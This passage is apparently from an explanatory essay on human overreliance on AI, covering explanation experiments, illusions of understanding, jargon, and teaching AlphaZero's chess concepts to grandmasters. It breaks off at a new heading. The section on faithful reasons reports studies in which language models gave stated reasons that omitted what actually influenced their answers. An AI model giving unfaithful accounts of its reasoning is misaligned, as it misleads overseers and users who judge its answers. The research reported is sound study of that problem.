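Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were among the first to test whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The researchers varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see its internal workings. They measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how far participants' own estimates departed from it, and whether participants noticed its errors. People who saw a transparent model with few features predicted its output better. But transparency made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

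Other researchers had reported that explanations improved decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these improvements had appeared only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team. People then do best by copying the AI, so anything that makes them agree with it will seem to help.

Bansal and colleagues instead used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants, so that each could make up for the other's mistakes. In experiments on three datasets, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, much as in the invented example.

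### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without examining them, a designer could try to make them think before they accept the AI's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's recommendation, while others had to wait for it or ask to see it. Taken together, these designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did.

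However, people tended to trust and like a system less when it made them perform better, so a company that chose its design by asking customers might choose the wrong one. The designs also gave the most help to people who enjoy mentally demanding tasks, who probably needed the least encouragement to think.

The standard way to measure reliance is itself a thinking-first design, because people answer before they see the AI's answer. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed may therefore have reduced the overreliance they were meant to measure. People who ask a chatbot a question usually have not written down their own answer first, so they may overrely on it more than the participants did.

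A more recent experiment seems to show an even simpler remedy, but its figures conflict. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) asked some students three questions about their own reasoning after they consulted ChatGPT. Those who answered the questions reportedly accepted 39.7 percent of its wrong advice, compared with 62.4 percent for those who did not.

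In the group without the questions, ChatGPT was right 66.3 percent of the time, and the students' final answers matched its advice 59 percent of the time. If they accepted 62.4 percent of the wrong advice, then of every 100 final answers, about 21 were wrong answers taken from ChatGPT and about 38 were right answers taken from it. Even if the students were right every time they rejected wrong advice, that would add only about 13 right answers, for an accuracy of 51 percent, but Ren reports 72.4 percent. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the experiment is not good evidence that the questions helped.

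Raees and Papangelis's review gives some support to thinking-first designs in general. Making people think, or giving them a second opinion, tended to improve appropriate reliance. Showing similar examples, highlighting important features and displaying the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect. But 20 of the 22 studies tested people without relevant expertise, and 7 used a simulated AI, so the findings may not hold for a specialist using a real program at work.

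### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that earlier explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because they saved people too little effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), they argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If the task is easy, people can do it themselves, so an explanation saves them almost no effort. If the task is hard and the explanation is just as hard to follow, they have little reason to read it.

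Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes how they tested this with mazes. Online workers had to find the correct exit from an easy, medium or hard maze, and an AI suggested one. Some workers saw only the suggestion, while others also saw one of these explanations:

- written directions for every turn
- the AI's route in red, drawn straight through any wall it crossed
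- a red route that stopped where it hit a wall
- a route that changed from red to blue where it hit a wall

The written directions did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much work as solving the maze. In the easy mazes, no explanation made a difference. In the hard mazes, the drawn routes reduced overreliance, and they worked better when the collision with the wall was easier to see. Offering a bonus for correct solutions also reduced overreliance.

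Suppose a worker earns 50 cents for each correct exit and expects the AI to be wrong one time in five. If she accepts every suggestion, she loses an average of 10 cents a maze. Checking is therefore worth up to 10 cents a maze to her if it would let her correct every mistake. She might spend a few seconds looking for a change of colour, but not two minutes following directions. If a correct exit paid $2, checking would be worth up to 40 cents.

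The same reasoning suggests that people will check less as AI improves. If the worker expects only one suggestion in a hundred to be wrong, checking a 50-cent maze is worth half a cent. Checking less is sensible when mistakes do little harm. In medicine, though, a mistake may harm someone else, and a busy doctor's own reasons to check may be much weaker than her patient's.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also asked workers to choose between solving a maze alone for more money and solving it with the AI's help for less. The workers gave up more pay for help with harder mazes, and they valued a simple explanation more than a complicated one. This supports the idea that they were weighing effort, although workers paid by the task have more reason than most people to save time.

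### What the meta-analyses found

The result of a single experiment may depend on its task, so researchers have combined the results of many. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from more than 100 studies. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a difference of −0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI explained its answers did not significantly affect this difference.

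Combining people with AI improved performance on tasks where people were better than the AI, but worsened it where the AI was better. One likely reason is that a person who knows the subject well is also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) repeats this kind of analysis as new studies appear, using AI agents to find the papers and extract their results with very little human involvement. Its estimate is less favorable to the combinations, at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The intervals overlap, so the two estimates do not clearly differ. The newer figure also depends on how accurately the agents read the papers.

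Neither average measures overreliance. The dermatologists did slightly better with the AI than alone but much worse than the AI, so a meta-analysis would record a loss. That loss came from rejecting good advice, since they were wrong in 1,251 cases where the AI was right, but right in only 490 where it was wrong. An explanation that persuaded them to accept more advice could have improved their accuracy, even if it also led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

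Reviews of medical studies are more favourable to AI. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 examined explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported benefits such as better accuracy or explanations that doctors found easier to interpret. But 22 reported problems such as extra mental work or overreliance, so at least 7 found both. Strong and colleagues did not combine effect sizes, and their counts treat small and large benefits alike. Many of the studies also compared doctors using AI with doctors working alone, which is an easier test than comparing them with either the doctor alone or the AI alone, whichever does better.

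### Explanations written by language models

Most of the early experiments used highlighted words, lists of features or simple diagrams as explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested paragraphs written by a language model on 320 people recruited online. Participants read facts about a person and judged either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount.

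Every participant saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76 percent of the time, depending on the task and the prompt. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers had instructed the model to give its prediction before explaining it, so the written explanation could not have helped produce the prediction.

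Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with no explanation, but the extremely persuasive explanation had less effect, perhaps because participants found its exaggerated language unconvincing. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) similarly found that explanations based on features or rules often fail to improve decisions.

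Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at the AI's right and wrong predictions. Acceptance of wrong predictions had risen as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. This would explain why reliance rose without improving accuracy. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it, although the paper's abstract presents the result as a finding. The result should count as a reason to run another experiment rather than as confirmation.

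In another exploratory analysis, about 31 percent of people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23 percent of those who saw a persuasive one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which ordinary users rarely do, so overreliance might be greater outside the laboratory.

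### Showing people the evidence

An explanation can also come with the material it is based on. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to evaluate an AI fact-checker. One claim it checked was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false, with a stated certainty of 31 percent. Participants could open two documents the AI had used, then chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

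One group saw only the verdict and the percentage. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict. For the windmill claim, the explanation was that the claim came from a misquotation. A third group saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, which listed where the evidence agreed or conflicted with the claim. Each participant judged eight claims, and the AI was wrong about half of them.

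| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong, but they did lead people to open fewer documents. People may have used the explanations as summaries in place of some of the documents.

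Participants also said they had used the evidence in about 68 percent of decisions, more than any other information. These are self-reports, but the record of opened documents shows that most people did at least look at the evidence. In earlier studies, people clicked links to sources only 10 to 28 percent of the time. Warren and colleagues instead put the documents on the same page. In a pilot study, people read them so closely that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to focus on the AI's verdict and set a limit of five minutes for each claim.

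Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. The results are consistent with this, but every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show that seeing the evidence prevented overreliance. Choosing to do more research when the AI was right was not necessarily a mistake, since a careful fact-checker might have done the same.

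Evidence can also mislead people who do not know where it comes from. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible, as they presumably would have done even if the statistics were made up.

### Cognitive surrender

Some people may not examine an AI's answer at all. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Psychologists often distinguish quick intuition (System 1) from slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add artificial cognition as System 3, which can support the other two or replace them.

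Three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants used a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. People with access to an AI assistant did better than people without it when the assistant was right, and worse when it was wrong.

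That pattern alone does not show that people stopped thinking, because anyone who reasonably follows a usually reliable adviser will do better when the adviser is right and worse when it is wrong. But the test makes surrender more plausible, because checking an answer about a bat and a ball takes a few seconds and needs no special knowledge. Someone who accepts "10 cents" from an AI has almost certainly not added up the prices. However, many people give that answer without any help, so researchers would need to know what each person was going to answer before seeing the AI's response.

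### Why people accept a wrong answer that comes with reasons

Vasconcelos's account, based on mental effort, best fits the maze results. It explains why a coloured line reduced overreliance when written directions did not, and why paying people more made them more careful. It also fits Warren's finding that participants read less evidence when they had an explanation to read instead. However, easy checking does not always prevent overreliance. People can check the bat-and-ball answer in seconds, yet wrong AI advice still lowered their accuracy. The account can explain this only if people saw no reason to check, which is possible but hard to test unless researchers also measure how likely people think a mistake is.

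People may also take an explanation as a sign of competence. This is sensible among humans, because someone who can give reasons for an answer usually knows more than someone who cannot. But a language model can give reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. This would explain why explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers in Bansal's experiments, and why even a neutral paragraph increased reliance in Marusich's. It also fits Steyvers's finding that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging the answers.

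The evidence for this account is indirect. If it is correct, Marusich and colleagues' most persuasive explanations should have been the most effective, unless people saw the exaggeration as a sign of incompetence. Warren's explanations did not significantly increase reliance. An explanation may also persuade people by its content. For example, a reader could be convinced by three real reasons in a student's record to expect a pass, without thinking any better of the AI.

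The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) argue that explanations rarely help because they rarely let people verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze is an exception, because people can reject it if it crosses a wall. A paragraph about why a student will probably pass offers no such test, because every fact in it can be true even if the student fails.

This account fits most of the cases in which explanations helped. Yang's saliency maps helped people notice an image classifier's mistakes, and they could see for themselves what was in each photograph. Doctors could also tell that the rule about asthma and pneumonia was wrong. Benedikt Leichtmann and colleagues (2024) found that explanations improved decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival, where people could compare what the AI pointed out with the mushroom. In the medical studies that Strong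 and colleagues reviewed, a highlighted area shows a radiologist where to look again.

The written maze directions also show why effort matters. They contained the same mistakes as the coloured routes, and people could have found them by following every turn until they hit the wall, but did not. An explanation therefore seems to help most when a mistake would be visible in it and finding that mistake takes much less work than doing the task. Neither condition prevents people from treating an explanation as a sign of competence, and they may be doing this when one condition is missing. To separate the accounts, researchers would need to vary how easy a mistake is to find while keeping the explanation's length and style the same.

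A saliency map would therefore reveal that a skin-diagnosis program had responded to a nurse's ink marks, but not that it had misinterpreted the border of a mole. The map would highlight the border whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

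## Why people feel they understand when they do not

A doctor who sees the border of a mole highlighted may feel that she understands the diagnosis, even if she could not explain what an irregular border has to do with cancer. Psychologists have found that people similarly overestimate how well they understand zips, toilets and snow. With AI, this overconfidence can do harm, because someone who thinks she understands an answer has less reason to look for other evidence.

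### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they can explain how something works until they are asked to. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant a complete mental blueprint and 1 meant little more than a vague picture (*Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Project Syndicate). They rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a can opener, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

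People rated their understanding lower after they had tried to explain. In two of the studies, the drop was about half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from before the attempt would be higher than a randomly chosen one from after it about 64 percent of the time, so the effect is clear but moderate.

The drop in people's ratings of their own knowledge was largest for causes, such as how a sewing machine works or why there are tides. It was much smaller for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for the plots of films, and there was no drop for procedures, such as baking a cake. One reason may be that people quickly find out whether they can remember a capital, whereas someone picturing a toilet sees the handle, the water and the bowl, and the picture feels like an explanation. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion strongest for things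 with visible parts. Keil (2010) notes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people asked to explain a toilet or a cylinder lock may come up with only one or two correct components.

### What the drop in ratings means

The traditional account is that people know roughly what kind of thing causes what, and mistake this outline for the details. This cannot be the whole explanation, because graduates in research cited by Gaviria and Corredor overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own degree but not everyday topics, such as how WiFi works.

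*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may answer an easier question than the one the researcher meant. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it and isn't interested in radio waves. A person who rates her understanding of how a zip works as a 5 may therefore be accurately reporting that she can use one. Similarly, a doctor might say she understands a diagnostic program because she knows which buttons to press.

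*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain a zip, for example, they said they knew less about how snow forms. This result is harder to fit with the idea that people discover a particular gap in their knowledge. Failing at one explanation seems to make people more modest in general, so the size of the drop in their rating for the zip does not measure how little they knew about it.

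People may also overrate their knowledge of things they feel they ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor had found that the illusion of understanding was larger for topics where knowledge is socially desirable, but that difference did not reappear when they tested 255 students on events in their country's history. Making some students memorise patterns while they rated themselves had no direct effect on the illusion. In an unplanned analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion. The illusion has held up well in many experiments, but psychologists have not agreed on its cause.

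### Counting other people's knowledge as one's own

People also feel they understand something when somebody else does. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes an experiment in which online participants reported understanding a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it well, although they had no basis for doing so. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with an AI's help overestimated what they knew.

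Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, cite a finding that people feel they understand more when they expect that an algorithm could explain itself, even if they never receive an explanation.

Keil thinks people can rely quite successfully on what others know, despite their own shallow knowledge, because they have a good sense of whom to ask. Scientists also rely on others, as the physicists Hardwig describes did when they used their colleagues' numbers.

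*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) lists nine illusions, one of which is admitting that one doesn't understand something but assuming that the best experts do. That assumption is correct for how a toilet works. It may be false for a neural network's classification of a mole, because the engineers who trained the network cannot say what led to that classification. A doctor may therefore feel reassured by the belief that experts understand the result when nobody does.

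### Empty reasons

In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone with five pages to copy ask people who were about to use a photocopier if she could go first. When she gave no reason, 60 percent agreed. When she said she was in a rush, 94 percent did. But 93 percent also agreed when she said "because I have to make copies", which gave them no reason to let her go first, since they had to make copies too.

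The effect disappeared when the favour was larger. With 20 pages to copy, 24 percent of people agreed when they heard the empty reason, the same as when they heard no reason, while 42 percent agreed when they heard about the rush. People apparently paid attention to what the reason said once it mattered to them. The experiment involved only 120 people in six groups, and it measured whether they agreed to a request, which they might have done out of politeness.

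Malin Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea with software in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food and gave them no explanation, an empty one or a real one. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But each group had only about ten people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

### Jargon

The evidence about technical language is much stronger. Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people. Some participants read circular explanations, which merely restate what they are supposed to explain. One such explanation of why some sweets give off sparks was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." The jargon version was "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released."

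Other participants read minimal explanations, or complete ones that gave every step between cause and effect. The table shows how many points higher or lower their ratings were with jargon than without it. Satisfaction ratings averaged about 3 for circular explanations and a little over 4 for complete ones.

| | Circular | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, jargon added | +0.68 | no clear change | no clear change |
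| Satisfaction, jargon replacing other words | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.39 |
| Comprehensibility, jargon added | no clear change | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Comprehensibility, jargon replacing other words | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.83 |

Jargon made only the worst explanations, the circular ones, more satisfying, and it never made explanations easier to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice that a circular explanation is missing something and assume that the unfamiliar term supplies it. Participants did report fewer gaps when a circular explanation contained jargon, even when the researchers had made the word up, for instance by changing "hydrolysis" to "dryholysis". They cannot have been learning from the meaning of an invented word.

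The author's perceived expertise doesn't by itself explain the pattern. Jargon made readers rate the author as more expert whether or not the explanation was complete, but it didn't make complete explanations more satisfying.

Cruz and Lombrozo also found ways to weaken the effect. In one experiment, people tried to answer a follow-up question that they could have answered only with a complete explanation. In another, they wrote their own explanations, which cut the advantage of jargon from about 1.1 points to 0.5. The researchers had expected people who read jargon to overrate the explanations they went on to write, but every group underrated them.

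Finding jargon reassuring can be reasonable. A technical term indicates that a subject has specialists, and in several of the experiments jargon made people more willing to defer to experts. But jargon is a poor guide to whether an AI's answer is right, because a language model can use technical terms as easily in a false answer as in a true one. Cruz and Lombrozo also worry that language models could learn to include jargon in their explanations by default because people respond to it.

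### Numbers

*The Who in XAI*, by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, tested whether people with a background in AI resist such cues better than people without one. Participants watched three robots. One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary sentences, another only announced each action, and the third displayed the numbers it used to rank its possible moves, without saying what they meant.

People with and without AI training both put unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Those with training tended to see them as something they could analyse, even when they could not work out what the numbers meant. Those without it tended to see them as a sign of intelligence.

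Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred explanations that were quantitative or that appealed to a more basic science. They point out that such explanations tend to make people feel they understand, whether or not they do.

### Three illusions in AI-assisted science

Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists who use AI are vulnerable to three illusions, including the illusion of explanatory depth. In their example, a scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97 percent accuracy believes she understands the phenomenon more deeply than she does.

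Shiffrin and colleagues give an older example of the same mistake. In the 1690s Isaac Newton considered whether it was most likely to roll at least one six with six dice, at least two with twelve, or at least three with eighteen. He correctly calculated that the first was most likely. The chances are about 67, 62 and 60 percent. But his verbal explanation was wrong, and would have led to wrong answers for slightly different problems.

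The illusion of exploratory breadth is the belief that scientists are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those they can test with their AI tools. For example, a psychologist who uses a language model in place of human volunteers can ask it thousands of questions about loneliness, but she cannot use it to observe how lonely people behave at a party. If most of her colleagues do the same, psychologists may forget the questions that require observing behaviour. Messeri and Crockett mention a precedent. When social scientists moved their studies online, they used questionnaires more and observed behaviour less.

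The illusion of objectivity is the belief that an AI has no point of view, or can represent everyone's. Some researchers hope that AI will judge scientific papers more fairly than human reviewers do. But an AI trained on past reviews could learn to favour the same universities those reviewers did, and an editor might accept its verdict as neutral because no person made it.

Some of these illusions have more evidence behind them than others. Dozens of experiments support the illusion of depth, though mostly in people who are not scientists. There is also evidence that researchers who use machine learning often claim too much. Messeri and Crockett think this probably comes from misunderstanding the limits of prediction. For the illusions of breadth and objectivity, they reason mostly by analogy. They show that new methods have narrowed research before and that varied teams often do better work,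 and infer that scientists will overlook these problems when they use AI. They present this as a risk to prevent, and do not oppose using AI in research.

In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, the psychologist Daniel Heck (2026) questions whether scientists suffer from such illusions in general. He points out that all scientific explanations are incomplete, so a scientist who treats hers as provisional is not deceiving herself. He recommends formal models and preregistration, in which researchers commit to a prediction before they see the data. Shiffrin and colleagues agree that incomplete explanations are useful. A partial understanding does little harm to people who know that it is partial and check it. Aircraft manufacturers, for example, have equations for airflow over a wing but still test their designs in wind tunnels.

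### Handing thinking to a language model

In *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, Nicole Cruz (2026) makes the stronger claim that large language models (LLMs) cannot think and that using them can weaken people's own thinking. (Cruz is a psychologist at the University of Potsdam, and not the Cruz of the jargon experiments.)

Cruz bases her case against machine thought on consistency. People cannot make sense of a statement and its opposite at once, so a contradiction makes them stop and reconsider. Language models contradict themselves and carry on. She concludes that they lack something all thinking requires.

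Cruz then considers the common comparison with pocket calculators. Calculators may have made people worse at mental arithmetic, but anyone can look up the rules of arithmetic. A language model may answer the same statistics question differently each time and cite evidence that does not exist. People also use these models for work that requires judgement, so Cruz expects that they will lose that judgement through lack of practice.

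Her article is a commentary with no new data, and she describes research on how language models affect thinking as very new and preliminary. She cites a few studies in which people who relied on a model engaged less with a task or learned less from it. She infers the rest from the general finding that skills fade without practice.

The claim about consistency is open to doubt. Keil describes children who insist that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins cannot fly, and adults who also hold contradictory beliefs, yet nobody concludes that these people cannot think. AI systems also do not always carry on past a mistake, since the proofs that passed Lean in 2026 had to be free of logical errors. *Six misconceptions about large language models* criticises both the view that these models understand nothing and the view that they think like humans. It credits them with considerable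 practical understanding within limited areas, and suggests asking which tasks a model can do reliably.

However, Cruz's warning about people applies whether or not machines think, since a student who copies essays from a thoughtful friend also gets no practice. The evidence supports a more moderate conclusion than hers. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, reports on a review which concluded that handing tasks to AI can erode particular skills, but that basic mental abilities are probably more resilient. Much depends on how people use the tools. A dermatologist who always reads the program's verdict first may get worse at judging moles, but she keeps practising if she decides on her own answer before looking.

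### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

Suppose a program writes that a mole is malignant "because the border is irregular", when it was responding to the ink a nurse had used to circle the mole. A dermatologist may find this explanation plausible, but it is not faithful, because it does not give the program's actual reason. "Because somebody had circled it" would have sounded foolish, but it would have been faithful and far more useful to the doctor.

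Researchers can test a language model's stated reasons by adding an irrelevant detail to a question. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but they justified their choices with arguments about the subject and almost never mentioned the pattern.

Newer models write out long chains of reasoning that can leave out what influenced their answers, even though the reasoning might seem to show what the models are doing. Researchers at Anthropic tested two of these models in 2025 by slipping hints into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint well under half the time.

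Those models are now old, and the rates may differ for current ones. The experiments also used hints that a model could follow without writing out any steps. The text is more likely to reflect how a model reached its answer when the problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. But a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model needed them.

An unfaithful argument can still be a good one. If a model guesses that a theorem is true and then writes a valid proof, the proof is sound wherever the guess came from. Faithfulness matters most when the reader cannot check the argument and wants to use it to judge whether the model used the right information. The doctor is in this position when she reads about the border. Human experts also give reasons that are rationalisations, as London argued about doctors.

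### When good writing stops being evidence

Mathematicians used to be able to treat bad writing as a rough sign of a bad proof before they had checked it. Terence Tao said in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician would also write terribly and emphasise the wrong things, but that AI "has broken that signal." A language model writes like a professional whether its argument is right or wrong.

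Good writing becomes weaker evidence that a proof is correct when AI can write flawed proofs well. Suppose half the proofs sent to a journal are correct, and that 80 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the flawed ones are well written. A well-written proof then has an 80 percent chance of being correct. Now suppose AI writes half of the flawed proofs, all of them well. The share of flawed proofs that are well written rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the chance that a well-written proof is correct falls to 57 percent. An editor who cannot tell which proofs AI wrote has to apply the lower figure to every well-written proof, including those by careful human authors.

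Good writing never guaranteed that an argument was correct. Andrew Wiles was an excellent mathematician, but a reviewer found a serious flaw in the proof of Fermat's last theorem that he presented in 1993, and he needed another year to repair it. Tao argues that style once helped readers decide which arguments deserved their time. He thinks that requiring AI to write its proofs in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean, would solve most of the problem. Readers of medical or legal arguments have no comparable check to replace the signal they used to get from style.

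### What a false sense of understanding replaces

Someone who knows that she does not understand an answer can ask how often such answers are right, or look for a way to test this one. If she feels that she understands it, she may do neither. A fluent paragraph can make a case seem so clear that a doctor forgets to ask how rare the condition is. If the condition affects 1 patient in 100 and the program is right nine times in ten, a positive verdict has an 8.3 percent chance of being correct, but the doctor may act as though the chance were 90 percent.

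The evidence for this last step is mostly indirect. The experiments on jargon measured how satisfied people were, and those on explanatory depth measured how people rated their own understanding. Chan's second lending experiment comes closer to direct evidence, since people who had learned one relevant fact about a borrower were willing to pay less for the explanation that would have shown them how to use it.

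However, jargon has been found to make people more willing to defer to experts, which suggests that they still know they need help. This is useful if they then consult a specialist, but if they regard the AI as the expert, they defer by accepting the answer it has already given them.

A doctor can test her own understanding by putting the program's paragraph aside and trying to explain the diagnosis to a colleague. If she gets stuck, she understood less from the paragraph than she thought, but the diagnosis may still be right. If Meyers is right that failing to explain one thing makes people doubt their knowledge of others, she may also become too unsure of things she does understand. She should therefore respond to getting stuck by looking up how common the condition is and ordering a test, rather than by rejecting the diagnosis.

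## How people learn what machines have found

A doctor who cannot explain a program's diagnosis can order a biopsy to check it, but the biopsy will not show how the program reached that diagnosis. If the program responds to a sign of cancer that dermatologists have never noticed, they cannot use the sign themselves until someone works out what it is. Researchers in other fields have tried to pass on what machines have found by extracting concepts from a trained network, rewriting an AI's proof for human readers, and training AI systems to write answers that people can check.

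### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that strong players did not already have. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another and that helps the other solve a problem.

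AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into thousands of numbers. The program also looks ahead by playing out possible lines of moves and replies, and chooses the one that leads to the best position. Schut and colleagues compared the numbers along the chosen line with those along lines that AlphaZero had rejected. They looked for a set of weights, one for each number, that would give the chosen line a higher score than the rejected lines at every step. If the chosen line produced the numbers 3, 1 and 2, and a rejected line produced 1, 1 and 2, a positive weight on the first number alone would give the chosen line the higher score. Many sets of weights may work, so the researchers represented the concept by the set with the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. When a plan works by preventing something, the chosen line has to score lower instead.

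The researchers first tested this method of finding weights on concepts that people had already labelled. For simple facts, such as which pieces were on the board, the weights gave the right ordering in 99 percent of new comparisons. The figure was about 92 percent for strategic themes and about 76 percent for concepts from Stockfish, another chess program. Adding a theme's weights to AlphaZero's own numbers could make it solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that the concept influences its moves.

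Many of the concepts found this way are familiar or apply to only one position. To find more advanced ones, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version's expected score against the weaker one is 68 points out of 100, so an idea that distinguishes them is one AlphaZero learned late in training.

Next, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the teacher in the concept's positions. This student trained on some of those positions and was then tested on unseen ones. Students improved much more after training on a concept's positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The teaching stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

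Finally, the researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and found the basic patterns in the numbers each set produced. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's patterns than from the human ones. This removed another 27.1 percent, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original concepts remained. The comparison tests novelty only indirectly, because grandmasters may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

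### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The surviving concepts had no names, so Schut and colleagues taught them through puzzles. Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, and then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles. They then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

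| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but one improved by only a single puzzle. If the puzzles had been independent and equally difficult, an overall improvement this large would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred. But the puzzles came in groups of four, and the second set may have been easier than the first. The researchers also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although they had made that comparison with the student networks. Such a group would have shown whether the players learned particular concepts or just got used to AlphaZero's style.

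The players' comments give better evidence of understanding than their scores do. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move White's bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn, then retreated it to that square. The pawn's advance leaves a weakness near Black's king, and in one line White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. The same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained what the advanced pawn would allow White to do later. This player had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on this concept, and found two of four afterwards.

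Teaching failed for another concept, which involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected its move in a puzzle afterwards. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so the scores may understate what they had learned. They may also overstate it, because a player can choose the same move as AlphaZero without understanding the plan behind it.

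### Go after AlphaGo

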